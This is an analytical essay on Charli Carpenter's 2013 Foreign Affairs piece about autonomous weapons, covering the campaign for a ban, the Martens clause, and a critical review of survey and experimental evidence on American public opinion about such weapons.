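# Charli Carpenter's "Beware the Killer Robots" and the early campaign against autonomous weapons

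## The 2013 campaign and the essay's argument

"Beware the Killer Robots: Inside the Debate over Autonomous Weapons" is an essay by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2013. It concerns weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. Earlier that year, a coalition of non-governmental organisations had begun pressing for a worldwide ban on such weapons. Carpenter set out to separate what people knew about them from what they could only guess.

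The remotely piloted drones that the United States was then flying over Afghanistan and Pakistan were not autonomous weapons, though people on all sides confused the two. The drones could find and follow a target, but a person, often on another continent, decided whether to fire, which kept a human "in the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report that did most to start the public argument, also describes weapons that attack by themselves while a person watches and can override them (a human "on the loop") and weapons that attack with no human involvement. It classes a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter.

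### From a scientists' committee to a campaign

Scientists worried about the direction of military robotics formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009. Peter Asaro, one of its founders, was still a spokesperson for the campaign a decade later, when he appeared on the Carnegie Council podcast *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). The committee's case was a moral one from early on. One contributor to ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* proposed the sentence "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a treaty. He expected near-universal repugnance at the idea to drive a global movement, though he gave no figures for that repugnance and nobody had good ones.

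Two documents from November 2012 formalized the argument. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic cited predictions that autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years and asked states to ban them by treaty before they did. A US Defense Department directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) describes the directive's policy. Commanders could use supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select human beings as targets. Autonomous weapons could also use non-lethal force, such as jamming, against equipment. Other uses were not banned, but they needed approval from senior officials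 before formal development and again before fielding.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began on the steps of Parliament in London on 22 April 2013, the date John Lewis gives in *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, endorsed the campaign, and more than 30 organisations soon belonged to it. That spring Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called on states to adopt moratoria on these weapons.

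### Why public opinion seemed to matter in law

Human Rights Watch based most of its case on humanitarian law, the international law that governs conduct in war, but one part came from a much older and vaguer text, the Martens clause of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. The drafters included the clause because they could not foresee every future weapon or practice. Under it, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by international law as it results from established usage and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeats the rule, with "dictates" in place of "requirements".

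If the public conscience is a source of law, public opinion about a weapon might bear on whether an army may use it, though lawyers dispute how much legal weight the Martens Clause has. Human Rights Watch made the connection explicitly. It conceded that opinion was divided, but held that many people found the idea of machines killing without supervision "shocking and unacceptable" and that states should take those people into account.

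The appeal to the Martens clause relied on slight evidence from a survey that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours developing autonomous weapons, had helped to run. More than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life. Arkin warned that, given the sample size, readers should treat the results as descriptive rather than quantitative, and Human Rights Watch called the evidence anecdotal. Carpenter recalled in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that this appeal led her to run her own survey. She found that 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed autonomous weapons, and the essay draws on that result.

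### The essay, step by step

Carpenter studies how advocacy groups choose their causes and why some causes attract no advocates. She interviewed the campaign's leading figures and attended its events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), her study of what science fiction contributed to the campaign.

Carpenter's essay starts from the complaint that both camps "have more speculation than facts on their side", as she writes in the extract she posted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Human Rights Watch, for example, argued that a machine could never reliably meet the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants in a war without uniforms, because it could not read intentions. Its illustration was plausible but speculative, since the machine did not exist. In it, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy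 guns near a soldier. A human soldier would understand the scene, while a machine might register one person running towards it and two people with weapons.

Defenders of autonomous weapons also relied on a machine that did not exist. Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check every attack in two steps. It would first check whether humanitarian law or the rules of engagement forbade the attack, and whether orders required it. If the attack passed, the software would estimate the likely military gain and civilian harm, and allow fire only if the attack met every ethical constraint and kept civilian harm as low as the military need allowed. Arkin believed that a robot built this way could obey the law better than frightened or angry soldiers do, but he accepted that it was too early to know whether the scheme would work. Joshua Foust, a less careful defender who blogged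 for *Foreign Policy*, wrote in May 2013 that autonomous weapons might make the decision to kill better than people do, and also that they were a phantom. Gubrud (2013), in *Foust's case for killer robots engaged*, pointed out that these two claims are hard to reconcile.

Beyond the thin evidence for particular claims, Carpenter makes the stronger argument that many of the claims cannot be tested at all. Humanitarian law requires attacks to distinguish civilians from combatants and prohibits civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain. Earlier campaigns against weapons could argue on those grounds. Landmines, for example, had been maiming farmers for decades, and campaigners could count the victims. For autonomous weapons, Carpenter writes, there is "no data or precedent" to weigh.

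In 2013 there was a little data from automated defences already in service, and both sides used it. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship with the computerised Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Human Rights Watch cited the disaster as a reason for great care with automated defences. Schmitt, who taught international law at the US Naval War College, cited it for the opposite purpose, because the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing while the crew, under stress, believed that it was descending to attack. The case is evidence about people and computers working badly together, but it does not show how a machine acting alone would have done. This supports Carpenter's point about the evidence available in 2013. Her point would weaken once armies used such weapons and somebody recorded the results.

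Carpenter finds the debate between the two camps converging on two questions. The first is whether governments or critics bear the burden of proving whether a new weapon meets humanitarian standards while the facts are uncertain. The second is whether letting machines make life-and-death decisions violates some deeper principle, even if the machines one day prove useful and lawful.

Carpenter grants that both questions are partly about values. But she finally argues that they are also partly empirical, because one can look at what international society has accepted in the past, and that on both questions the people urging caution stand on "firmer ground".

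Heyns had written in the *Guardian* that, beyond all the legal problems, the overriding question was whether machines should be allowed to decide whether human beings live or die. Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that this "question of principle" was already a legal argument, because the Martens clause brings moral revulsion into the law. That is why a survey matters so much to her case. But a precedent shows only that states once accepted a rule, and a survey shows only that many people recoil from something. A philosopher who thinks that killing by machine is no worse than killing by artillery could accept both findings without changing her mind.

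### Who has to prove what

Existing law gives the cautious side some support on the burden of proof. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law. Human Rights Watch relied on this rule, and Schmitt, the group's sharpest legal critic, agreed with much of what it said. He thought that even states outside the protocol, such as the United States, must review a new weapon before using it, and he noted that US policy required two reviews of an autonomous weapon.

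They disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. In an Article 36 review, the government that wants a weapon assesses that one weapon and its intended use. This is a much weaker constraint than a rule that states must give up a whole class of weapons until someone proves it safe.

Schmitt based his objection to a ban on a distinction that he accused Human Rights Watch of blurring, between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and lawful weapons that people use unlawfully. Biological weapons are of the first kind, since an army may not use them even against enemy troops. A rifle is legal, though shooting a civilian with it is a crime. Schmitt put most conceivable autonomous weapons in the same category as the rifle. He argued that even a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could be lawful if its operators used it only where there are no civilians, for instance against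 tanks in remote desert or from warships on the high seas far from shipping lanes. A machine meant for cities would have to tell them apart, and existing law would already forbid one that could not.

This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are illegal as a class, but a weaker one to the campaign, which was asking for a new treaty, because states can ban lawful weapons by treaty. A campaigner could also reply that weapons built for the desert tend to end up being used in towns. Human Rights Watch noted that the countries likely to field these weapons first had mostly been fighting insurgents who hid among civilians. Schmitt thought that limiting a mission's area and duration would deal with this problem.

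Schmitt's argument against a new treaty was different and concerned the burden of proof. No fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, so a ban would rest on speculation. It might also lead to more civilian deaths, if a future machine with better sensors or non-lethal arms could do a job with less harm than a crewed aircraft. Schmitt admitted that nobody could yet say with authority that such machines would be less harmful, but added that nobody could rule it out. That uncertainty alone cannot show whether deployment or a ban should wait. Human Rights Watch argued that governments should hold off on deployment because states find it harder to give up a weapon once they have spent money on it, so a mistaken delay is easier to undo than a mistaken deployment. This seems the better argument if the delay is temporary, but it is somewhat weaker as a case for a permanent treaty ban.

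The burden of proof may not have to fall on one side. The philosopher Maciek Zając argued in 2024 that it falls on different sides for different claims, and separating the claims makes the 2013 dispute easier to work through. A developer can test whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and outsiders mostly can't, so it is fair to ask the government for proof. It is less fair to ask it to disprove Human Rights Watch's prediction that autonomous weapons will make leaders quicker to start wars, because it's hard to see how any defence ministry could do that in advance. No test will settle whether killing by machine is wrong in itself, so whoever claims that it is owes an argument. Carpenter treats all three claims as a single question about whether the burden falls on governments or civil society, and her verdict for the cautious side looks much safer on the claim about distinguishing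 soldiers from civilians than on the other two.

### Does the ban on blinding lasers carry over?

Carpenter's conclusion relies heavily on precedent, so the quality of the precedents matters. She discussed several on Duck of Minerva in May 2014, while diplomats were meeting in Geneva about autonomous weapons, to argue against the view that such weapons are inevitable. One was the protocol banning lasers that cause permanent blindness, which states agreed on in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. An older one was the expanding or "dum-dum" bullet, which the Hague Convention of 1899 outlawed early in its history, although British forces had already fired it in colonial wars.

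These cases refute the claim of inevitability, because states have given up weapons they were able to build. Whether they would give up autonomous weapons is less clear, because people disagree about how much states sacrificed by banning blinding lasers. Carpenter wrote that the lasers had considerable military utility and that many nations had invested in them. Schmitt, who called the protocol the only contemporary case of a ban before fielding, thought it had deprived states of very little, since a laser that dazzles for a few minutes generally serves the same military purpose as one that blinds for life. Readers of Carpenter's post were harsher. One pointed out that the protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so blinding someone by accident is no violation, and suggested that any state would sign that. Another wrote that the Pentagon had drafted the text. A third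 thought autonomous weapons were so much more valuable in battle than lasers or dum-dums that the comparison hardly helped, and suggested chemical weapons as a closer match. Schmitt's point is the most damaging to the comparison because it explains why the laser ban came easily, and that explanation does not apply to autonomous weapons. Militaries want autonomous weapons for their speed and endurance and to save their own soldiers, and there is no obvious harmless substitute.

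The other difficulty is that a blinding laser is a fairly distinct object, whereas autonomy is a way of operating that plenty of weapons already had to some degree in 2013. The US Navy had carried the Phalanx gun since 1980 and described it as able to search for, track and engage incoming missiles on its own. Israel's Iron Dome recommended a response to each incoming rocket and gave its operator a moment to approve it. South Korea was testing a sentry gun on its northern border that needed a human command to fire, though an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

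Human Rights Watch classed the missile defences as "automatic" rather than autonomous because they run through set routines in a structured setting. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, however, includes supervised weapons, so Schmitt described Aegis and the Patriot missile system as supervised autonomous weapons that US forces had operated for many years. Under that definition, the comparison with the lasers fails because states would be banning weapons they already relied on.

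A narrower ban would fit the precedent better. The 1995 protocol banned only lasers designed to blind people, and a treaty could similarly forbid, for example, mobile weapons that hunt people while allowing ship defences. The Pentagon had already made a similar distinction when it barred supervised defensive weapons from selecting humans as targets. The laser ban therefore supports the view that states can renounce a clearly defined kind of weapon early, but it offers little support for a general rule that governments bear the burden of proof for new military technology.

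### A line on a spectrum

In a comment under Carpenter's extract, a reader who signed himself Dave, and who said he did not speak for the US Air Force or the Defense Department, argued that inventing a category called "killer robots" does the discussion a disservice because autonomy in weapons is a spectrum. Almost every modern weapon, he wrote, has some gap between the last human action and the effect, and a control system fills it. Even a longbow has such a gap. He added that guided missiles are lethal and partly autonomous, some more so than a Predator drone, yet nobody finds them sinister. He also doubted that a taboo would hold, because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, combine computing and communications technology that anyone can get.

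Carpenter conceded much of this. She agreed that autonomy is a continuum and thought that Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon had both treated it as one. She also agreed emphatically that people were confusing drones with autonomous weapons, and said that the campaign did not want a taboo on drones, even armed ones that keep a human in the loop. But she did not concede that a continuum rules out a limit. If treaty talks came, she expected one of the interesting disputes to be about where on the continuum a weapon goes too far. She suggested that a weapon might count as fully autonomous when it no longer needs a person's consent to fire, or only when a person can no longer veto the computer's decision.

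Carpenter is surely right that a limit can be useful even where there is no natural dividing line, as with the legal age of adulthood. But her two candidate tests, consent and veto, lead to very different treaties. A consent test would prohibit existing missile defences in automatic mode, even with a supervisor, whereas a veto test would allow them and perhaps much else. Human Rights Watch quoted the military analyst Peter Singer on the land-based version of the Phalanx, whose operator has a veto only on paper, with about half a second to overrule the machine and rarely any inclination to try. Human Rights Watch saw the problem but left it open, writing that further study would have to determine how much autonomy is acceptable.

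## The 2013 survey of American opinion

Carpenter put two questions about autonomous weapons on one of the polling firm YouGov's omnibus surveys, which carry questions from several clients at once. A thousand American adults answered online between 10 and 12 May 2013, less than three weeks after the campaign's launch in London. Carpenter published the exact wording, the overall results and a margin of error of 3.6 points in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*.

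The press release from Carpenter's university, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), calls the thousand respondents a random sample, which isn't quite right. According to YouGov's *Panel methodology*, anyone can join the firm's panel, and the firm chooses whom to invite to each survey. To make the respondents resemble the country, YouGov looks for panel members who are similar to the people in a target sample based on census data. Carpenter reports that it matched them on gender, age, race, income, region, education, party, voter registration, ideology, political interest and military status.

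Everyone on an online panel has some experience with computers, and matching can't correct for a trait that every panel member shares, though it can correct for too many graduates or too few Republicans. That experience could affect answers to a question about machines, but it is hard to say in which direction.

The survey's 3.6-point margin of error covers only random sampling error. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of 3.1 points, so the higher figure presumably allows for the way YouGov builds and weights its samples. The UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *Methodology Statement* (2026) gives 4.05 points for a more recent YouGov sample of the same size, after such an adjustment. With a margin of 3.6 points, Carpenter's sample of 1,000 is about as precise as a simple random sample of 740. That is precise enough for her main result, because opponents of the weapons outnumbered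 supporters by 29 points.

### The two questions

For the first question, respondents were told that a human controller pilots a drone remotely, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons able to make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". They were then asked how they felt about "the trend toward using" completely autonomous weapons in war. For the second, they were told that some non-profit citizen groups had launched a campaign for a global treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life", and were asked whether they would support it.

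| Answer | Autonomous weapons | The campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Of those surveyed, 55% opposed autonomous weapons and 26% favoured them, while 53% supported the campaign against them and 19% opposed it. Strong opponents of the weapons were the largest single group, but opposition reached a majority only with the 16% who were somewhat opposed.

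The first question is about a trend, but the press release reports disapproval of that trend as opposition to "the development of autonomous weapons". Someone might dislike where war is heading and still want the United States to develop the weapons because its rivals are doing so.

Carpenter has defended the plainness of her wording. YouGov advised her not to prime respondents by giving them arguments or scenarios before they answered, and she wrote on Duck of Minerva in 2016 that she had simply asked people how they felt. Her defense is mostly fair, since the question mentions no benefits or accidents, but the wording does steer people a little. When a reader of Duck of Minerva asked in 2013 whether she was attacking a straw man, Carpenter replied that she had "primed respondents to think specifically about future autonomous weapons not drones". Some steering was probably unavoidable because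 people so often confused autonomous weapons with drones. The steering also means that respondents were probably not picturing a ship's gun like the Phalanx.

The second question is less neutral because it describes the campaign by its most attractive aim. A person can want human involvement in every decision to kill without wanting to outlaw a class of weapons. "Involvement" could also mean either that a person must approve each attack or that a person can only call one off. The 53% therefore shows support for some kind of human control, but is weaker evidence of support for any particular treaty.

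Carpenter reports in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* that many of the 19% did not object to a ban but thought that only the military should make such decisions. One wrote, "Let those who want the ban be the ones who fight in person." The 19% should therefore not be read as support for the weapons.

### Soldiers, veterans and other groups

According to the press release, 73% of active-duty troops opposed autonomous weapons, including 65% who were strongly opposed, the highest share of strong opposition in any group. Among veterans, 63% were opposed, including 50% who were strongly opposed. Among people with family in the military, 62% were opposed.

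Neither the press release nor Carpenter's articles include the number of troops who answered, but it cannot have been large. About 1.4 million Americans were on active duty in 2013, so a representative sample of 1,000 adults would include about six of them, though YouGov's panel may have supplied more. If the percentages are unweighted, the smallest group that could produce both 73% and 65% is 26 people, with 19 opposed, 17 of them strongly. Weighted percentages could come from fewer people.

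If the sample included 30 troops, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 16 points (1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 30)), so the true figure for the armed forces could be anywhere from 57% to 89%. The bottom of that range is barely above the 55% for the whole sample. The formula also assumes simple random sampling. YouGov's margin was 3.6 points instead of 3.1, and a proportional increase would raise the margin for the troops to about 18 points, which is as large as the gap between them and the whole sample. There were more veterans, perhaps 90 if the sample reflected their share of the adult population, but a group of that size has a margin of about 10 points, and they differed from the whole sample by only 8.

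Pollsters who want to know what a small group thinks recruit more of its members. When the Pew Research Center (2023) compared methods of online polling, it aimed for 5,000 adults in each sample to limit the error for demographic subgroups. For Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024), researchers at Carpenter's university worked with YouGov to survey 750 active-duty troops and veterans and 750 members of the general public, with margins of error between 3.9 and 4.5 points. The 73% figure did not come from a comparable sample.

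The 2013 figures give some reason to think that soldiers were no more supportive of autonomous weapons than civilians, if the few soldiers on YouGov's panel were typical. They can't establish that soldiers were the most opposed. Carpenter relies on this stronger claim in openDemocracy, where she argues that supporters of the weapons would defer to the military and that the military is even more opposed than the public.

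The political breakdown is more useful to Carpenter's case. She found opposition across the political spectrum, and it was strongest on the far left and the far right. If people had merely been repeating their party's line, one would expect a split between the parties. Men were slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons, while women were more likely to say they did not know enough to hold a strong opinion. People with more education and people who followed the news were also more opposed, which is slight evidence against the idea that the opposition came from ignorance.

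### Did the label frighten people?

Critics of the campaign said the public was hostile because "killer robots" is a frightening name. Gregory McNeal, writing in *Forbes*, had accused Human Rights Watch of using scare tactics. Carpenter used the survey to test this explanation and described the test on Duck of Minerva. In the first question, 500 people read about "robotic weapons" and the other 500 about "lethal robots". In the second, 500 read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and 500 about "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She found almost no difference between the wordings, and none beyond the margin of error. She concluded that the organisations were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

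The test would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 7 points. Halving a sample multiplies its margin of error by the square root of two, so the stated 3.6 points become about 5 for each half. Comparing the halves combines the uncertainty of both, which multiplies the margin by the square root of two again, to about 7 points. Any smaller observed difference would have been within the range expected from chance. If the label had changed opinion by 7 points, the test would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. Researchers usually want at least a four-in-five chance, which would have required a true effect of about 10 points.

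The test makes it very unlikely that the label produced most of the opposition, though it does not rule out a smaller effect. If "lethal robots" had added 7 points, opposition would have been about 58% or 59% in one half and 51% or 52% in the other, and opponents would still have far outnumbered supporters in both.

The test was also mild. Both halves of the sample had already read the same sentence about weapons that make their own firing decisions, so the switch from "weapons" to "robots" came after the most alarming information. The words "killer robots" appeared only in the second question, as part of the campaign's name. Reading a word or two in a questionnaire is also very different from seeing months of news stories with pictures of the Terminator.

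The same survey contained a second experiment that bears on the Terminator, which Carpenter described in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). All the respondents said which of a list of popular films they had seen, but half did so before the question about weapons and half after it. Neither the order nor having seen *The Terminator* made a significant difference. (It does mean that half the respondents gave their supposedly unprimed opinion after being reminded of films about murderous machines.)

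Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at her university, used what appear to be the same thousand respondents in a 2018 journal article, which they summarised on the political science site Good Authority. The label still had no significant effect after they controlled for other influences on opinion. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and more so if the film questions came first. This pattern appeared only among the most devoted fans. It may be real, but it was found in a small part of the sample, while two tests on the whole sample found nothing, and such results often fail to replicate. It would also be hard to tell whether the films made people wary or wary people like those films.

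### What people wrote

The survey also asked people to explain their answers in their own words, and Carpenter bases much of her argument on what they wrote. The percentages show how many people dislike autonomous weapons, but not whether they dislike them for moral reasons, which matters if the Martens clause is about conscience.

Carpenter's first analysis, in June 2013, covered 500 comments, about half of the total. She coded each passage by the kind of reason it gave and counted the codes. Among opponents, the most common reason was that machines cannot match human judgment of a situation. Many also wrote about accountability, empathy or the risk of error, and a good number called the idea terrifying or repulsive. Among supporters, the most common reason was what she called "force protection", the hope that the weapons would keep American troops safe.

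A year later she went back over the coding to separate humanitarian reasons from self-interested ones, as she explained on Duck of Minerva. In the fuller results, published on Good Authority, supporters wrote about protecting "our troops" or national security, and few mentioned foreign civilians. Almost nobody made Arkin's argument that autonomous weapons might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. The vast majority of opponents gave moral or humanitarian reasons, and three of their four most common codes were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". One respondent wrote, "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Some opponents also had practical worries, such as that terrorists might hack the weapons or that a future tyrant might turn them on Americans, and a very small number feared a robot uprising.

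This is the most interesting part of the survey and probably the best evidence that the opposition was more than a reaction to the word "robot". It also depends most on Carpenter's own choices. She counts a wish to save American soldiers as self-interest and a wish to spare foreign civilians as humanitarian. This follows the spirit of humanitarian law, which exists largely to keep armies from putting their own advantage first. But a mother who wants her son to come home alive may also be reasoning from conscience. Counting the protection of soldiers as a moral reason would remove much of the contrast between the two camps. Carpenter also doesn't say in her articles whether a second person coded the comments independently, which is the usual check on this kind of work.

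A different difficulty concerns the opponents. "Robots can't understand what they're doing," one of them wrote, and the most common reason in the first pass was of this type. It sounds like a moral objection, but part of it is a prediction about what machines can do. A person who opposes autonomous weapons because they would shoot children by mistake might change her mind about a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. A person who thinks that only humans should decide to kill would not. Carpenter saw plenty of the second view in the comments and called it "human nationalism", the feeling that certain acts belong in human hands. The published results don't show how many of the 55% held that view alone. (Horowitz, a political scientist whose own experiment came later, adds in Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, that people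 often find moral attitudes hard to put into words.)

### The respondents who were "not sure"

Carpenter also used the comments to interpret the 18% who were not sure about the weapons. In her view, most of them leaned towards caution, so the 55% may understate the opposition. She quoted five of them, including one who wrote, "Generally, without additional info, I'm opposed," and another who wrote that it "sounds like something I would oppose".

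Carpenter's reading that the undecided mostly wanted caution is plausible, but five comments out of about 180 respondents are weak evidence for it, and she doesn't say how many of the others wrote something similar. The second question offers a rough check, since one might expect undecided people who wanted caution to welcome a campaign for human involvement in decisions to kill. Support for the campaign would then exceed opposition to the weapons. In fact, 53% supported the campaign while 55% opposed the weapons, and the share who were not sure rose to 28%. These results give her reading little support, though they don't refute it, because some people may be wary of both the weapons and activists.

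Carpenter makes a similar adjustment to the supporters, noting that many who "somewhat" favoured the weapons had reservations, for example that the machines must not kill women and children. But some of those who were "somewhat opposed" presumably had reservations too, and might have accepted an autonomous weapon that only shot down missiles. Considering only the supporters' reservations can raise the estimate of opposition but not lower it. Her phrasing also makes support look smaller than it was. She writes that "of those who did not outright oppose" the weapons, only 10% strongly favoured them, but the 10% is a share of all respondents. Among those who did not oppose the weapons, nearly a quarter strongly favoured them.

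Carpenter also acknowledged that she was new to survey research and that the coding might change as she worked through the remaining comments. In 2016 she still called the study "very preliminary". She noted that it covered only Americans, while the diplomats who wrote of the public conscience probably meant opinion around the world. She added that international law requires American policymakers to take American opinion into account anyway, but the status of the Martens clause is too disputed to support so strong a claim.

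One reader of Duck of Minerva doubted that any survey could measure a public conscience. Many Americans, he noted, had believed that Saddam Hussein was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. He would give more weight to *opinio juris*, the beliefs of states about what the law requires, and to how people respond when someone argues openly for autonomous weapons. Carpenter replied that the clause was probably meant to let the humane impulses of ordinary people check the colder calculations of political and military elites, though she said she was no historian of the period. She added that better-educated and better-informed respondents were more worried. That weakens the objection that the public is ignorant, but it doesn't address the reader's other point, that a society works out its conscience through debate. The 1,000 respondents answered alone at their computers and had not yet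 heard such a debate.

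## Experiments and polls since 2013

In an experiment published in *Research & Politics* in 2016, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania tested how hearing an argument for autonomous weapons affects people's opinion of them. He asked some Americans a version of Carpenter's question with no added context. He told others that the weapons would protect US troops from attack, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not more effective.

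When Horowitz gave respondents no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% favoured them and 15% were unsure. Support rose significantly when he presented the weapons as more necessary. He concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was "too early to argue" that public opposition puts autonomous weapons in breach of the Martens clause.

Carpenter and Horowitz both noted that his baseline, like hers, showed more opposition than support. His margin was much smaller, at 10 points compared with 29 in 2013, and opponents fell short of a majority. Horowitz used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, so the smaller margin doesn't show that Americans had become more favorable to the weapons.

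### Carpenter's objections and Horowitz's reply

Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had asked leading questions, all slanted the same way. In comments on her own survey, people had raised worries such as civilian deaths, malfunctions and wars that start too easily. Horowitz tested none of these. She wrote that if she had described robots turning on their masters, he "would have been the first to cry foul".

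Horowitz admitted that he had no condition in which the weapons were worse than the alternatives. He explained that Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, so he tested whether good news could change their minds, and he expected that bad news would increase opposition. That is a reasonable design for a first experiment, since it would have been strong evidence of deep opposition if good news had changed nobody's mind. But Carpenter is right on this point, because the experiment can't show where opinion would settle after people had heard both sides.

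Horowitz had modelled his experiment on a study of nuclear weapons by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. As a supporting example, Carpenter wrote that those researchers had not bothered to measure the effect of civilian deaths, but a reader corrected her. In one version of the study, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy a Syrian laboratory but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39% of subjects preferred the nuclear strike.

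Horowitz made the stronger argument about neutral questions. He pointed out that nearly every survey question frames its subject, including Carpenter's, and that hers would count a pacifist who dislikes all weapons as an opponent of autonomous ones. He also argued that most people know little about the subject, so many answers may be what the political scientist John Zaller calls "non-attitudes", with no settled opinion behind them. If so, a plain question records a first reaction, while lasting opinions form as politicians and campaigners debate the issue.

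Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed most about conscience. Carpenter thought Horowitz's experiment measured when people will set aside their moral views for practical reasons. In a comment under his reply, she wrote that he had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer" his survey questions. She compared this with polls on torture, in which a majority of Americans stayed opposed during the Bush years even when pollsters offered scenarios favourable to torture. Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, and that the Martens clause does not forbid people to weigh costs and benefits when forming a moral view.

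He had only measured whether context changes opinion, but he also drew a conclusion about the Martens clause, and Carpenter objected to that step. She was right that a shift in opinion doesn't by itself reveal a shift in conscience. Her own appeal to majority opposition has the same weakness, though. If a majority against the weapons is evidence about the public conscience, then it matters how easily that majority shrinks.

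Carpenter also argued that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed even after he had primed them with favourable scenarios. This figure is hard to use because 48% opposed the weapons without priming, and neither Carpenter nor Horowitz believed that the scenarios had increased opposition. The 50% presumably comes from one condition or from a differently worded question.

In 2018, Carpenter and Young reported a link between devotion to science fiction and opposition to autonomous weapons. The finding concerns where that opposition comes from more than whether it would hold up against counterarguments. Carpenter's earlier study, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, looked at campaigners, so it can't show how films affect the public. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) later studied the subject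 across countries, with a survey in France, India, Japan and the United States.

### Error, responsibility and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, avoided the pacifist problem by making people choose between two weapons. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose pilot picks the target remotely or one whose computer picks it. Both drones keep the troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

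Only 7% of the control group, who read nothing about the size of that risk, preferred the autonomous drone. Other groups read that the risk was equal for both drones, or that it was modestly or much higher for the piloted one. The researchers report the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the share choosing the autonomous drone divided by the share choosing the piloted one. Telling participants that the risks were equal doubled the odds, which implies that about 13% chose the autonomous drone. Telling them that the piloted drone's risk was modestly higher multiplied the odds by another 10.24, which implies about 61%. Among those told it was much higher, the share was about 66%, but this further rise was not statistically significant.

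This result is harder for Carpenter to dismiss than Horowitz's. The troops were safe in every version, so a wish to protect them can't explain the shift. People changed their choice in order to spare civilians, which is a humanitarian reason by Carpenter's standard. Many seem to have preferred the pilot because they thought a pilot would make fewer mistakes. A separate sample of 300 people estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% on average for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

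The experiment also found an aversion that beliefs about error don't fully explain. About seven in eight people still chose the pilot when told that the risks were equal, and about a third did when told that the pilot was much more likely to misidentify civilians. Some may not have believed what they were told. Others probably thought, as one respondent in the control group put it, that killing "needs to be done by human hands". But a choice between two drones can't show how many people would want a ban, because someone may prefer the piloted drone and still find the other acceptable.

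Human Rights Watch and others had argued that nobody could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people. To test whether this worried the public, the researchers told one group that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. This assurance made no significant difference, although a single sentence may not have been enough to reassure anyone. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought legal accountability would be harder to establish with an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it. Respondents rarely mentioned responsibility when explaining their choices. The public seems to recognise the problem without basing its opinion on it.

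To study dignity, the researchers questioned 836 of the original participants again a month later. They asked whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution device would be a more serious violation of prisoners' dignity. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside when that drone was more accurate. Some of the correlation was to be expected, because the second question is almost a direct question about autonomous weapons. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical than killing by a pilot, yet 71% saw no difference in dignity. Many people apparently feel that such killing is wrong but don't explain it in terms of dignity, as philosophers do.

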